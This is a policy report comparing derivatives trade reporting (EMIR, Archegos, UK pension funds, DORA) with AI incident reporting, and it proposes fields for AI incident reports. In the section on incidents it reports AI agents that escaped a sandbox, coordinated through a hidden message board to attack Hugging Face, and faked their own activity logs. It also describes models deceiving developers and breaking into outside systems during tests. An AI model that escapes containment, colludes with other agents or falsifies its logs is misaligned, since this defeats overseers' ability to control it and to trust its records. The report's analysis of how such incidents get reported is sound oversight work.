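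Supervisors use the data to follow the market on automated dashboards, which break it down by asset class, contract type and firm type, and track collateral. In 2023, when credit default swaps on European banks became volatile and several US regional banks got into trouble, they used the same data to look for exposures in their own countries.

Imperfect data is more useful when supervisors use it daily, because they can see changes even if the totals are wrong. If the same 10 percent of contracts lack a value every day, the reported total is always too low, but it still doubles when the true total doubles. This stops working when the missing share changes, so analysts need to know which firms have started or stopped reporting.

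ESMA's account of the crisis gives no example of a decision that the data changed. The best evidence that the data helped is that busy supervisors kept consulting it.

### Testing a rule before it applies

EU firms must clear certain derivatives through a central counterparty once their positions exceed a clearing threshold. A recent reform, EMIR 3, changed which positions count toward that threshold. Non-financial companies now count only derivatives that are not cleared through a central counterparty, so ESMA had to propose new thresholds.

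ESMA used EMIR data to work out each firm's positions, count the firms above the existing clearing thresholds, and simulate how many would exceed the proposed ones. Financial firms face two tests, one on uncleared positions and one on total positions, so ESMA ran both. It wanted thresholds that would exclude most firms, cover most of the notional amount, and catch roughly the same firms as before. Without trade reports, it would have had to survey firms.

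ESMA also used the reports to decide which derivatives trade often enough for their prices to be published quickly. It found that trading in credit default swaps was concentrated in standard five-year contracts and the newest versions of the main European indices. Most other contracts traded rarely, so publishing a large trade immediately could expose a dealer that had not yet hedged it.

These tasks are easier than spotting a crisis, because ESMA had months to do the work and one firm's mistake was unlikely to change the result.

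### From raw reports to a usable number

A Bank of Italy study shows how much work comes before any of this analysis. Bianchi, Sorvillo and colleagues, in *EMIR data for financial stability analysis and research*, used reports from January 2021 to April 2023. Their method had these main steps:

1. **Collect the reports.** The data came from four repositories and were usually two trading days old. Some repositories seemed to send the bank too few records, and others possibly too many.
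2. **Clean the amounts.** The team used the notional amount and a few other fields to find faulty records.
3. **Remove duplicates.** If both parties had reported a trade, the team kept the report from the party it considered more reliable.
4. **Drop trades within a group.** A swap between two subsidiaries of one bank does not expose the group to anyone else.
5. **Add the collateral.** The team used portfolio codes to link firms' collateral to their trades.
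6. **Compare the result with other sources.** For Italian banking groups, the totals were close to those in the banks' separate reports to supervisors.

Cleaning the data and removing duplicates greatly reduced the number of records. The last step is reassuring, but it covers only the banks, which supervisors already knew well. Many of the other firms in the data have no second set of accounts for comparison.

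An invented example shows how each choice affects the answer. An analyst wants to know a bank's total swaps with outsiders and finds five records:

| Record | Notional amount reported | What it really is |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | €200 million | A swap with a dealer |
| **2** | €200 million | The dealer's report of the same swap |
| **3** | €300 million | A swap with a US fund, which does not report |
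| **4** | €500 billion | A €500 million swap with three extra zeros |
| **5** | €400 million | A swap with the bank's own subsidiary |

The true total is €1 billion, but the raw records add up to €501.1 billion. Dropping the implausible fourth record leaves €1.1 billion, removing the duplicate leaves €900 million, and removing the internal swap leaves €500 million. The fourth swap exists and only its reported size is wrong, so an analyst who deletes every strange record will get a sensible-looking total that omits half the value of the bank's swaps.

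Someone therefore has to decide whether each strange number is a mistake. At the European Central Bank (ECB) and the European Systemic Risk Board, a program flags unusual values and an expert judges them, according to Agostoni, Calabrese and colleagues in *A small step for EMIR, a giant leap for transparency*. Some firms make a single error and fix it within days. Others get the same kind of trade wrong every time, so their errors are predictable. The hardest cases are a few "chaotic entities" that report implausible values with no pattern. A sudden jump in a contract's value may also mean that the firm has just corrected an old error.

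Collateral data are worse, partly because no international code identifies the portfolio that a collateral payment covers. Agostoni and colleagues also found that firms changed their reporting criteria over time. Nobody had required firms to reconcile their collateral figures, so comparing the two sides' reports could not expose the errors.

Cleaning the data cannot supply information that firms never reported properly. Two fields might help an analyst tell whether a firm is hedging or speculating, but Bianchi and colleagues judged both too unreliable to use. So an airline protecting itself against fuel prices can look the same in the data as a fund betting on them.

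### Archegos in 2021

Archegos was a family office, a firm that manages one family's money. It bet on a handful of technology and other shares through total return swaps, in which a dealer pays the client any gain on a share and the client pays the dealer any loss. The dealer usually buys the share as a hedge, and the client deposits only a fraction of the share's price, called initial margin, against future losses.

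The average margin on Archegos's swaps at Credit Suisse fell from 20 percent to 7.5 percent in 2019, according to the bank's own inquiry, which ESMA's *Leverage and derivatives* (2022) cites. At the lower rate, $100 million of margin supports about $1.3 billion of shares instead of $500 million, and a 7.5 percent fall in the shares wipes it out. Some dealers also fixed the margin amount when the swap began, so if the share price then rose by 80 percent, a 7.5 percent margin would cover only about 4 percent of the new price.

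On 22 March 2021 one of the main shares in Archegos's portfolio fell by nearly 7 percent, and others followed. Archegos could not meet its dealers' demands for cash and defaulted on 26 March. The dealers sold the shares they had bought as hedges, which pushed prices down further. Together the dealers lost more than $10 billion, including $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse.

ESMA later found hundreds of Archegos's trades in the EMIR data, from eight counterparties in six banking groups. Between mid-January and mid-March, the notional amount that firms in the European Economic Area reported rose by about 365 percent. At the end of February, five shares made up 80 percent of Archegos's bets on rising prices. In mid-March, its position in one share was 35 times what it had been the previous August. A week before the default, that position was almost twice the share's average daily trading volume,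 so the dealers could not have sold their hedges quickly without moving the price.

No dealer could see a client's total position across all dealers. If a client has swaps on 5 percent of a company's shares with each of eight dealers, each dealer sees 5 percent, and only someone with all eight reports sees the full 40 percent.

EU supervisors could combine reports in this way, but they had only some of the reports. UK banks had supplied most of the reported Archegos trades in 2020 and stopped reporting under EMIR at the end of that year because of Brexit. Archegos's total in the EU data therefore dropped just before the firm's fastest growth. An analyst who watched only the total could have concluded that Archegos was cutting back.

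American regulators had less information. Reporting of swaps on single shares began only on 8 November 2021, more than seven months after the collapse. Family offices were also exempt from the confidential reports that US hedge funds file about their strategies and borrowing.

### The UK pension-fund crisis of 2022

Many UK pension schemes invest in liability-driven investment (LDI) funds. When interest rates fall, a scheme needs more money today to cover pensions it will pay decades from now. LDI funds offset this with government bonds and swaps that gain value when rates fall, often using borrowed money. When rates rise, the scheme's long-term finances may improve, but the fund must immediately find cash for collateral.

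On 23 September 2022 the UK government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. Yields on long-term government bonds rose by more than a percentage point within days. LDI funds sold bonds to raise cash, which pushed yields up further and led to new demands for collateral. The Bank of England began buying bonds on 28 September to stop the spiral.

ESMA staff have since shown how supervisors can test for this danger. They studied EU funds that follow LDI strategies in sterling, combining three datasets. EMIR data covered the swaps, SFTR data covered borrowing against bonds, and reports under the EU's rules for alternative investment funds (AIFMD) described the funds themselves. They then revalued every swap under a series of interest rate shocks to estimate how much collateral the funds might have to provide.

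Suppose a fund receives a fixed 3 percent on £100 million for 20 years, and all market rates are 3 percent, so the swap is worth nothing. If rates rise to 4 percent, the fund receives £1 million a year less than it would on a new swap, and its loss is about £13.6 million. If rates rise to 5 percent, the loss is about £24.9 million, which is less than double because higher rates also reduce today's value of future payments. A fund with £20 million in cash could cover the first loss but not the second. A supervisor can calculate the loss from the swap data, but needs the other datasets to judge whether the fund could pay.

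This method also works without the valuations that many firms fail to report, because the analyst calculates each swap's value from its terms. The reported amount, rate, end date and direction still have to be correct.

ESMA published part of the work in 2025, too late for the crisis. Some of the information had been available in 2022, but it was scattered:

| | Archegos | UK pension funds |
|---|---|---|
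| **Data that did not exist** | US reports on single-share swaps, and hedge-fund-style reports from family offices | Regular reports on pension schemes' leverage and how fast they could supply cash |
| **Data that another authority held** | UK banks' trades, which EU authorities lost at the end of 2020 | Reports on funds based in Ireland and Luxembourg, which went to those countries' supervisors |
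| **Data that nobody analysed in time** | The rapid growth in swaps that EU counterparties reported in early 2021 | The effect of such a fast rise in yields on the funds' swaps, borrowing and cash together |

The missing analysis probably mattered most in the UK case. The Bank of England had examined the risks of leverage in LDI funds in 2018, so officials knew where to look. They needed to calculate the effects of a severe enough shock, and they needed good enough data from other authorities to do so.

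Archegos was harder to find, because nobody had a reason to search for its name. A program that flagged every client whose swaps on a few shares had more than quadrupled in two months would have caught Archegos, but it might also have flagged many harmless funds that had started small. The two banks that lost most were Swiss and Japanese, so EU supervisors would also have had to persuade authorities outside the EU to act.

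### Was the information hidden in plain sight?

O'Malia, the chief executive of ISDA and once a critic of the early US swap data, argues that repositories already hold the parties' identities, the size and value of their contracts, and measures of risk. He cites ESMA's Archegos study as proof that the data can reveal a dangerous build-up. He says regulators should spend more on cleaning and analysing the data and sign agreements to share it, because "simply asking for more data" will not solve the problem.

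The ECB says the quality of the reports restricts what it can learn from them. According to ESMA, the ECB's dedicated tools for monitoring derivatives have not overcome limits in data quality, which remain "a significant impediment" to making full use of the data. Agostoni and colleagues, who work at the ECB and the European Systemic Risk Board, say firms, including central counterparties and large financial institutions, have shown limited commitment to checking their data before sending it. When these researchers see an odd pattern, they often cannot tell whether it reflects a market event or a reporting mistake.

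ISDA's members pay to produce the reports and the ECB's analysts have to clean them, and each side wants the other to do more of the work. O'Malia is right about Archegos, where the reports were good enough to show the danger even though data quality was worse than it is now. But ESMA knew which firm to look for and could examine its trades by hand. An automatic search across the whole market also runs into every other firm's errors, and each false alarm takes up an expert's time.

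*Emir data may have exposed Archegos, but not in real time* (2022) reports that banks' risk officers also doubted that supervisors' data would prevent another Archegos. The banks setting margin could not see the combined reports. Supervisors would have had only a few weeks to spot the problem and either warn the banks or make them demand more margin.

### Swap data replace an older scheme

On 17 July 2026 the CFTC stopped requiring routine reports on large traders' swaps in physical commodities, which it had required since 2011, according to Gibson Dunn's *Derivatives, Legislative and Regulatory Weekly Update (July 17, 2026)* (2026). For these reports, dealers, clearing firms and clearing organisations had to add up each trader's swaps and convert them into the equivalent number of futures contracts. For example, a swap on 1 million barrels of oil equals 1,000 futures contracts of 1,000 barrels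 each. The CFTC could then combine a trader's swaps and futures to see whether the trader was large enough to distort the market.

The CFTC had always meant the scheme to be temporary. Its rule, *§ 20.9 Sunset provision* (eCFR), allowed it to end the scheme once it found that repository data would let it "effectively surveil trading" in these swaps. In *Sunset of Large Trader Reporting (LTR) for Physical Commodity Swaps*, a letter, ISDA, the futures industry group FIA, and SIFMA (2026) said that this condition had been met and that the old reports could cost a firm well over $1 million a year.

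The decision is a sign of progress, since the CFTC once struggled even to load the repositories' data and now receives data on open swaps from all of them in the same format. But it is not strong evidence that the data is good. Commodity swaps still have no standard product code. The CFTC also said it made "limited use" of the old reports, according to FTF News, so it had a reason to drop them whether or not the replacement was good. It could provide stronger evidence by calculating the same traders' positions from the old reports and the repository data, then publishing how often the results agreed.

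The risk is limited because traders must still keep records and answer the CFTC's special calls for information, as Regulation Tomorrow notes. If the repository data look wrong, staff can ask a firm directly, but only if they notice the problem.

### Staff, shared tools and access

EU authorities now have far more capacity than the two economists who combined the public US swap data in 2013, but that capacity is spread across more than 100 organisations. The ECB has run a dedicated system for derivatives data since 2017. A small national supervisor cannot easily build its own, so sharing tools can prevent a lot of duplicated work.

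In 2025 ESMA and the national supervisors set up a network for people who build supervisory software. More than 300 national experts are on its mailing list. The network's first survey found over 400 projects, some finished and some barely begun, and members have shared the source code of more than 20 tools. Sharing code can also help supervisors clean the same data in the same way, which makes them less likely to reach different totals.

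ESMA has also started using generative AI, including a general assistant for staff and an agent it built to find inconsistencies between credit rating agencies' press releases and their data. ESMA and several national supervisors tested AI models that look for market abuse, and ESMA is now deciding whether to adopt them. None of these projects is designed to clean derivatives reports. AI could do some of the expert's work of judging strange values, but it would still need evidence from outside the report to distinguish a real €500 billion position from a typing error.

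Better software does not help an analyst who cannot get the data, and US swap reports are split between the SEC and the CFTC. A fund using the kind of strategy Archegos used might hold $10 billion of swaps that gain if certain shares rise, and partly offset them with an $8 billion swap against a broad share index. The SEC collects the reports on the share swaps and the CFTC the report on the index swap. Neither agency alone can see that the fund is partly hedged, or that it would lose heavily if its chosen shares fell while the rest of the market rose. In 2026 the two agencies agreed on a framework for sharing derivatives data and analysis, according to A-Team Insight's *Swap Data Was Supposed to Deliver Transparency*.

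The agreement lets the agencies share data but does not merge their systems, so analysts still have to join records that follow different rules. Unlike the Federal Reserve and SEC in 2008, the two agencies signed without waiting for a crisis, but they still need to practise using the agreement.

### Why some uses worked

The successful projects began with questions narrow enough that analysts could tell which records they needed. To work out how much cash a group of funds would need if interest rates rose by one percentage point, for example, analysts need a list of the funds, a few fields for each swap and a calculation. They can't identify the records they need in the same way for a question as broad as whether anyone is taking dangerous risks. But supervisors who ask only narrow questions will find only the dangers someone has already imagined, so they also need broad searches and enough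 staff to investigate the false alarms.

Supervisors also learn more by using the data regularly. An analyst who looks at the same market every morning learns which firms always report late and which large numbers are normal. ESMA (2026) says better data and wider use reinforce each other. This is plausible because analysts find errors that automatic checks miss, but finding an error improves the data only if the firm that made it hears about it.

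Questions about a faulty report often take a long route to the firm that filed it. The Bank of Italy receives many of its reports from Dutch, Cypriot and German firms, and Bianchi and colleagues say it is difficult or even impossible to get an explanation of a single report. If an analyst in Rome finds an error in a Cypriot firm's report, they normally have to raise it through ESMA and the Cypriot supervisor. Agostoni and colleagues say this system causes bottlenecks and long delays. ESMA now sends national supervisors automatic alerts with the faulty records attached, which should speed up one part of the process.

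## How far does the comparison carry over to AI?

Trade reporting covers billions of routine events, while AI incident reporting covers a few unusual ones. Lessons about handling huge numbers of records therefore have little bearing on AI incidents, but lessons about definitions, identifiers and checks still apply, because faults in them damage small datasets too. AI deployment reports, if governments required them, would be much more like trade reports.

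### Trades, incidents and deployments

| | Derivative trades in the EU | Frontier AI incidents | Frontier AI deployments | Where the comparison holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reports** | 184,000 counterparties | Probably a few dozen developers at most | The same developers | Neither |
| **Number of reports** | 13.8 billion events in 2025 | Probably a handful a year in the US states, more in the EU | Perhaps thousands a year | Neither |
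| **How standard the subject is** | Most contracts have common terms | Each incident has its own story | Fairly standard: a model, a version, a product | Deployments |
| **Second report** | The other party must file one | A victim may notice, but has no duty under the AI laws to report | None, though cloud companies and customers have some records | Neither, or only partly |
| **When the facts are known** | Terms on the first day; the value changes daily | Over weeks or months | Basic facts at release; use changes constantly | Deployments |
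| **What the reporter gains by silence** | Little, apart from the cost of filing | It may avoid lawsuits, investigations and bad publicity | It keeps commercial secrets | Neither |

A bank knows when it has made a trade because someone there agreed to it, but an AI developer first has to notice an incident and then decide whether the law covers it. Monitoring software does not catch every incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

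The facts can also take months to emerge. OpenAI detected irregular activity in May 2026, well before the Hugging Face hack became public, according to Mission Local. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own tests until days later, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. In late August, outside investigators reported that about 1,200 agents had found a hidden message board and about 700 had joined the attack. A report filed in July would probably have lacked these details.

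Some of the agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs. Unlike a swap, an AI agent may alter the evidence its developer needs to write an accurate report.

Hugging Face was like the second party to a trade because it had its own evidence of what happened. But a victim may see the damage without knowing the cause, and if a model deceives its developer inside the company, outsiders may never notice.

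The biggest difference may be that an AI developer has more reason than a bank to keep quiet. An ordinary trade is legal and the detailed report is confidential, so a bank has little reason to hide the trade. A developer that reports an incident gives officials evidence of its own failure. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack voluntarily, and California later subpoenaed and sued the company. KQED pointed out in July that other developers, including Meta, could have had similar incidents without disclosing them, and Meta later disclosed one.

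A large bank that reported no trades for a week would attract attention at once, but a developer could report no incidents for a year because its models are safe, because its monitoring is poor or because it has decided not to report them, and outsiders couldn't tell which. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at an August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

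### The case for simply reading the reports

If a state office receives ten incident reports a year, an official can read them all in a morning and phone each developer with questions, so the office does not need a special file format or a data quality indicator. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) draws on fields outside finance, namely civilian nuclear power, aviation and life-sciences research that could also serve harmful purposes. In aviation, investigators learn a great deal from a single crash.

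Fixed categories could also hide what is new about an incident. Sidhu and colleagues note that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. They also warn that most incidents would now fall under "other" if the categories were based on early-2010s technology. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, offers several classification schemes, but nobody has applied any of them to all its incidents. If a regulator had made developers choose from a short list of causes in 2025, the list might have omitted agents that leave one another secret messages.

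These are good reasons to ask for a written account in every report and not to copy the CFTC's 128 data elements. But an official who reads every report still needs to know which model each one is about and whether two reports describe the same event.

### Why ten reports can still mislead

Suppose that in 2027 two developers each discover a fault that has led a model to deceive them five times, with each episode serious enough to report. Developer A files five reports, while Developer B files one that covers all five episodes. California's annual summary would then show a total of six, although there were ten episodes and two underlying faults.

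If Developer B files separate reports the next year and nothing else changes, the total rises from six to ten, and legislators see a 67 percent increase. In the EU's derivatives data, a change in one firm's reporting habits would usually be too small to notice among 35 million records. Sidhu and colleagues list whether a repeated failure is one incident or several as an unsettled question.

The total could also mix mandatory reports with voluntary ones. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report critical safety incidents involving models below the frontier threshold, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. The law does not require the form to identify the model, so a higher total could reflect more incidents or only more voluntary reporting.

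A phone call can clear up some of this, but only if the official notices the problem and the people who handled the incident still work for the developer. It does little to help an analyst in another state who has never seen the report.

How much comparability matters depends on what the reports are for. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for future policy. One well-investigated accident can provide such evidence. But legislators will also want to know whether incidents are becoming more common and which safeguards fail most often, and they can learn this only from comparable reports. Singer and colleagues say California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

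### What happened when EU financial firms reported technology incidents

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is the closest real test of the comparison. Since 17 January 2025, it has required banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms to report major technology incidents, such as a long outage of a payment app. Like AI incidents, these incidents are unplanned, differ from case to case and take time to explain.

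Firms report in three stages:

1. **Initial notification:** within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it.
2. **Intermediate report:** within 72 hours of the initial notification, with more detail.
3. **Final report:** within a month of the latest intermediate report, with the root cause.

If a bank's payment app fails at 9 a.m. on a Monday and the bank classifies the failure as major at 11 a.m., it must notify its supervisor by 3 p.m. If it sends the notification at 3 p.m., its intermediate report is due by 3 p.m. on Thursday. The supervisor learns of the problem quickly, and the bank does not have to guess the cause on the first day.

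Under DORA, firms decide whether an incident is major by looking at how many clients and transactions it affected, how long it lasted, how far it spread, what data they lost, how critical the service was, what the incident cost and whether it harmed their reputation. EU rules set thresholds for these criteria and prescribe report templates, so DORA began with far more detailed instructions than the US state AI laws provide.

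In June, the EU's banking, insurance and markets authorities published their first joint account of the results, the *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (European Supervisory Authorities, 2026). It covers 3,383 major incidents, or 0.18 per firm subject to the law, which implies about 19,000 firms. It includes only incidents for which firms had submitted a final report by 5 February 2026. This excluded about 15 percent of the incidents firms had notified, so the original number was probably close to 4,000. The incidents that take longest to explain may also be among the most serious, so leaving them out could make the year look better than it was.

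ESMA and the other authorities had no full set of automated checks in 2025. They focused first on getting the reports to the right supervisors securely, then ran basic checks, which about 93 percent of submissions passed. Before the authorities could calculate any statistics, staff had to remove stray characters, correct country codes, translate some entries into English, combine fields that meant the same thing and work out which version of each report was the latest.

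Some fields were still unreliable after the data were cleaned. Some firms entered a date in the field for money recovered after an incident. The European Supervisory Authorities could not use about a third of the entries in that field because they followed such different logic. Firms reported no costs for almost 40 percent of incidents, although under official guidance staff time spent on an incident counts as a cost. Another 15 percent had no entry for costs. The authorities acknowledge that firms may have reported costs incorrectly, but they still conclude that the incidents seem to have had a very limited monetary impact. The data are too weak to support much confidence in that conclusion.

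ESMA also found that the types of firm it supervises interpreted the requirements for what counted as a major incident differently. One firm applied the criteria in its own way for a long period, which raised the total for its whole sector. The sector consists of trade repositories and other companies that handle regulatory data, so the firm, whose name is not public, is itself in the business of reporting.

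Even a correct total would have counted some events more than once. Each firm that suffers a major incident must report it, so one failure at a shared supplier can lead to dozens of reports. Monthly totals rose after an outage of the euro area's main payment system in February and a power cut across Spain and Portugal in April. Banks accounted for more than 60 percent of the year's incidents, and payment companies for another 16 percent. Both had been reporting similar incidents since 2018 under an older law, so their experience with reporting may explain part of the difference between sectors. The authorities warn against treating the number of incidents as a measure of risk.

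The number of reports cannot explain these faults, since the EU's trade repositories take in an average of about 4,000 new or updated reports every nine seconds. DORA had definitions and templates from the start, which the CFTC's first swap rules largely lacked, but it had no automated checks to enforce them. The authorities planned to add those checks in 2026, along with feedback on errors.

Supervisors still learned in the first year that failures at outside companies caused nearly a third of incidents, and that about a third of incidents affected more than one country. These findings can hold despite some bad records because each rests on about a thousand reports. If a state has only ten AI incident reports, one or two bad records could change its findings.

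Frontier developers are few and have strong technical staff, so they may avoid some of the simpler mistakes. But financial firms interpreted the criteria in different ways even though they already had supervisors and long experience with official forms. Developers will have to apply vaguer criteria, such as whether a deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

### Earlier attempts to borrow from finance

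*Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok, 2025) proposes a global database of AI incidents in financial markets, modelled partly on EU post-trade reporting. Regulators would file the reports, and part of the database would be public. Each record would have 15 mandatory fields, including the region, the kind of AI system, the size of the price movement and whether a person was supervising. An incident would qualify if AI-driven trading moved a price by more than 5 percent or trading volume differed from its 30-day average by more than 20 percent.

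The paper provides evidence of a gap in public records. The researchers searched regulators' websites for cases since 2010 and found 20 trading errors that they attribute to AI. None appeared in any of four public AI incident databases.

The evidence that the proposed database would work is much weaker. Gupta and colleagues say it could warn of market crises and detect manipulation, but they tested it on 2,999 artificial records that a program generated from the 20 real cases. Such records can show that software accepts the format, but not how real incidents spread or how often they occur. In the statistical test for systemic risk, the model explained only 3 percent of the variation. One sample record describes a 14.5 percent price movement that affected the market while no person was supervising, and is marked as not needing a regulator's attention.

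The researchers found no significant difference between regions and concluded that risks spread uniformly across the world. But failing to find a difference does not prove there is none, particularly when the data are artificial.

Their database also leaves out all dates and times so that nobody can identify the firms. Two regulators could then report the same event without knowing it, and nobody could tell whether incidents were becoming more frequent. The paper begins with the fall in Japanese and US share prices on 5 August 2024, but the database could not record that date. Keeping exact times confidential and publishing only the year would be a better compromise for regulators.

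Governments can also reuse an existing financial reporting channel for AI incidents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) warns that such a channel keeps its original criteria for what must be reported. An AI incident that causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction may not have to be reported, however serious it is. DORA covers incidents that compromise the security of a firm's systems, so a firm would probably not have to report that its lending model had wrongly rejected thousands of applicants while the software ran normally.

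According to the same study, established financial regimes are better than any of the AI-specific rules it examined at requiring firms to look across their incidents for common root causes.

The study also describes two ways to address underreporting. FREE-AI, a framework prepared for India's central bank, recommends a "tolerant, good-faith approach" to encourage financial firms to disclose AI incidents. Under South Korea's guidance for the financial sector, a concern that an incident may occur is enough to require a report. The Korean approach leaves firms less room to argue that an event falls below the threshold, but it could also produce many reports about incidents that never occur.

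### Which faults to expect

AI incident reports will probably have the faults that made early swap data hard to compare. Developers will interpret terms such as "loss of control" differently, and some will report events that others leave out. Without a shared reference number, officials may count one event several times when it appears in reports to California, New York, Illinois and the EU. Errors in first reports to the US states may also go uncorrected, because developers do not have to amend those reports. Missing reports could be a worse problem than in derivatives, because developers have more to gain from not reporting and officials have no steady flow of filings in which they would notice a gap.

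Deployment reports would share more of the faults of trade reports, because they would describe something that continues and changes. User counts would go out of date, as swap valuations do. One developer might count accounts, another monthly users and a third requests to its model, much as swap dealers used different units. A model sold both directly and through a cloud company might appear under two names, and a retired model might stay on the list, like a swap whose end nobody reported.

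The lack of a standard format is a particular risk for these reports. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill that became SB 53 noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' public safety disclosures. The CFTC's first swap rules also did not set a standard format.

Neither kind of AI report should overwhelm a regulator's computers. If 20 developers each updated 50 deployment records every month, they would file 12,000 records a year, which would fit in a spreadsheet. Regulators should also see few of the mismatches between reports that take up so much of EU firms' time, because the AI laws rarely require two companies to report the same event. That will save work but make errors in a developer's report harder to find.

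## What should an AI incident report contain?

An incident report should give officials enough comparable facts to connect it with other reports, along with a written account of what happened. The state forms require four items, none of which identifies the model. Researchers have published much longer lists of fields, but even these leave out some simple facts, such as the date the developer discovered the incident.

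### Start from the questions

The CFTC required more than a thousand fields for each swap but could not find a position that newspapers had already reported. An AI regulator could avoid this by first writing down what it wants to learn from many reports together, then requiring only the fields that would help.

| Question | Fields that help to answer it |
|---|---|
| **Has this failure happened before?** | Model and version, what the model did, when, links to earlier incidents |
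| **Could it happen at other developers?** | Cause, outside companies and software involved |
| **Did a safeguard fail?** | Which safeguards existed, whether each one worked, failed or was off, and what finally prevented harm |
| **How long did it go unnoticed?** | Dates of the start, end and discovery, and who discovered it |
| **How bad was it, and how bad could it have been?** | Deaths, injuries, losses and people affected, and the worst harm that was likely |

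An incident report should include a field if some possible answer would change what an official does next. For example, an official who learns from a report that a safeguard failed can ask which other products rely on it.

### Two published lists

Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) list 29 criteria for reporting AI incidents in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, which they wrote for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They collected 88 possible criteria from four sources, including a public database of AI incidents and a portal for product recalls. They kept the 10 that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 others.

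Seven of the 29 are required: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the country, the developer, and the name and version of the system are optional. A report could meet every requirement without stating which system was involved or when the incident happened.

This makes sense for a form that anyone can use, because a victim may not know which model caused the harm. But a developer should know, so a regulator of developers should make more of the criteria compulsory, which Perset and colleagues allow. It could also drop some criteria, such as which of the OECD's principles for AI (fairness or accountability, for example) the incident concerns, because the answer seems unlikely to change what an official would do.

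*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), provides a list specifically for mandatory reporting, with nine components divided into 31 elements. It recommends that mandatory reports cover all 31.

| | State forms | OECD | Dixon and Frase |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Size** | 4 items | 29 criteria | 9 components, 31 elements |
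| **Compulsory** | All 4 | 7 | All |
| **Incident identifier** | No | No | No |
| **Model and version** | No | Optional | Through an attached model card |
| **Date of the incident** | Yes | Optional | Start and end |
| **Date of discovery** | No | No | No |
| **Safeguards already in place** | No | No | Yes |
| **Severity** | No | Five levels | Seven factors, no scale |

The safeguards element is the most useful one that Dixon and Frase include and the OECD leaves out. Some other items on their list are burdensome, such as an ethical impact assessment, which could take longer to write than the rest of the report.

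### Near misses

The two lists also classify incidents and hazards differently. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which an AI system leads to harm, and a hazard as anything that could plausibly lead to harm. Dixon and Frase divide the OECD's hazards in two. They define a near miss as an event in which luck or an intervention narrowly prevented harm, and they use "hazard" only for an unsafe condition that has not yet produced any event. They would require reports of near misses and make reports of hazards voluntary.

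Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting systems in nine US industries. They found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, and their own working definition includes near misses.

Suppose a regulator hears of 17 problems with self-driving cars. Two cars crashed, ten drove through stop signs at empty junctions, and engineers found faults in another five before the cars left the garage. Under the OECD's definitions, there were 2 incidents and 15 hazards, while under Wei and Heim's there were 12 incidents. If two countries had these same problems but used different definitions, a journalist comparing their incident totals might conclude that one country's cars were six times as dangerous as the other's.

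Near misses belong in the reports because they usually have the same causes as accidents and there are more of them. They can also show what prevented the harm. The main objection is that almost any odd behaviour "could have" caused harm, so developers might send the regulator too many reports or decide for themselves what to leave out. It would help to require reports only of near misses in which a model acted without permission on a person or system outside the company. That would cover the Hugging Face hack but exclude a model that misbehaved in a sealed test.

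Each report should then state whether harm occurred and, if not, whether the developer's own safeguard, someone else's safeguard or luck prevented it.

### Would two people fill in the form the same way?

People can easily classify the same incident differently under the existing schemes, as Sidhu and colleagues warned. According to Perset and colleagues, the AI Incident Database uses one scheme with 70 criteria and another with 18. Dixon and Frase found that the incident databases and frameworks they examined rarely had a systematic way to judge severity.

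A regulator can test its form at little cost before launch by giving two officials the same 20 past incidents, asking each to label them separately, and comparing the answers. The raw agreement rate can be misleading because some labels will match by chance. Suppose each official labels 15 incidents as near misses and 5 as harmful, and they agree on 16, or 80 percent. Two people who assigned labels at random in the same proportions would agree 62.5 percent of the time on average (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

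Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the officials achieved. Here it is (0.80 − 0.625) ÷ (1 − 0.625), or about 0.47, so they achieved less than half. After a result this low, the regulator should rewrite the definitions or add examples, then test again. Developers should take the test too, since they will fill in the real forms.

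### Naming the model and the incident

The OECD's field for the system's name and version is open text, so one developer could write "Claude Haiku 4.5", "Haiku 4.5" and "claude-haiku-4-5" in three reports, and a search for one would miss the others. The same thing happened with banks' names in derivatives data.

Dixon and Frase want a model card attached to the report. The card describes a model in detail but may not show which version was running, and some models have no card. The models that broke into outside systems during Anthropic's security tests included an internal research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A developer should therefore give every model, including those it never releases, a permanent code when it first uses the model, and a new code whenever it retrains the model. The report should also state which tools the model had and which safeguards were running,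 because a model that is harmless in one product can be dangerous in another.

The incident needs its own code as well, and the developer should use it in every report to every authority. If four authorities each assign their own number when a report arrives, one event will have four numbers. Because the developer files most of the reports itself, it can create the code without waiting for another party to supply it, unlike the parties to a derivative.

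Other people may report the same event without knowing the code. Regulators should link these reports to the developer's and keep both, because deleting duplicates would lose any details that appear in only one report. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in which air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the reports in a US aviation database and added information to another 7 percent that someone else had already filed.

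Codes also have to remain usable when investigators learn more about an incident. If they discover that one incident was two, the regulator should issue a second code and record that it was split from the first, so that anyone who looks up the original code finds both.

### Severity and cause

The OECD's severity levels are hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. This scale combines whether harm happened with how serious it was or could have been. If an analyst sorted reports by level, an AI system that almost poisoned a city's water would rank below one that broke a window.

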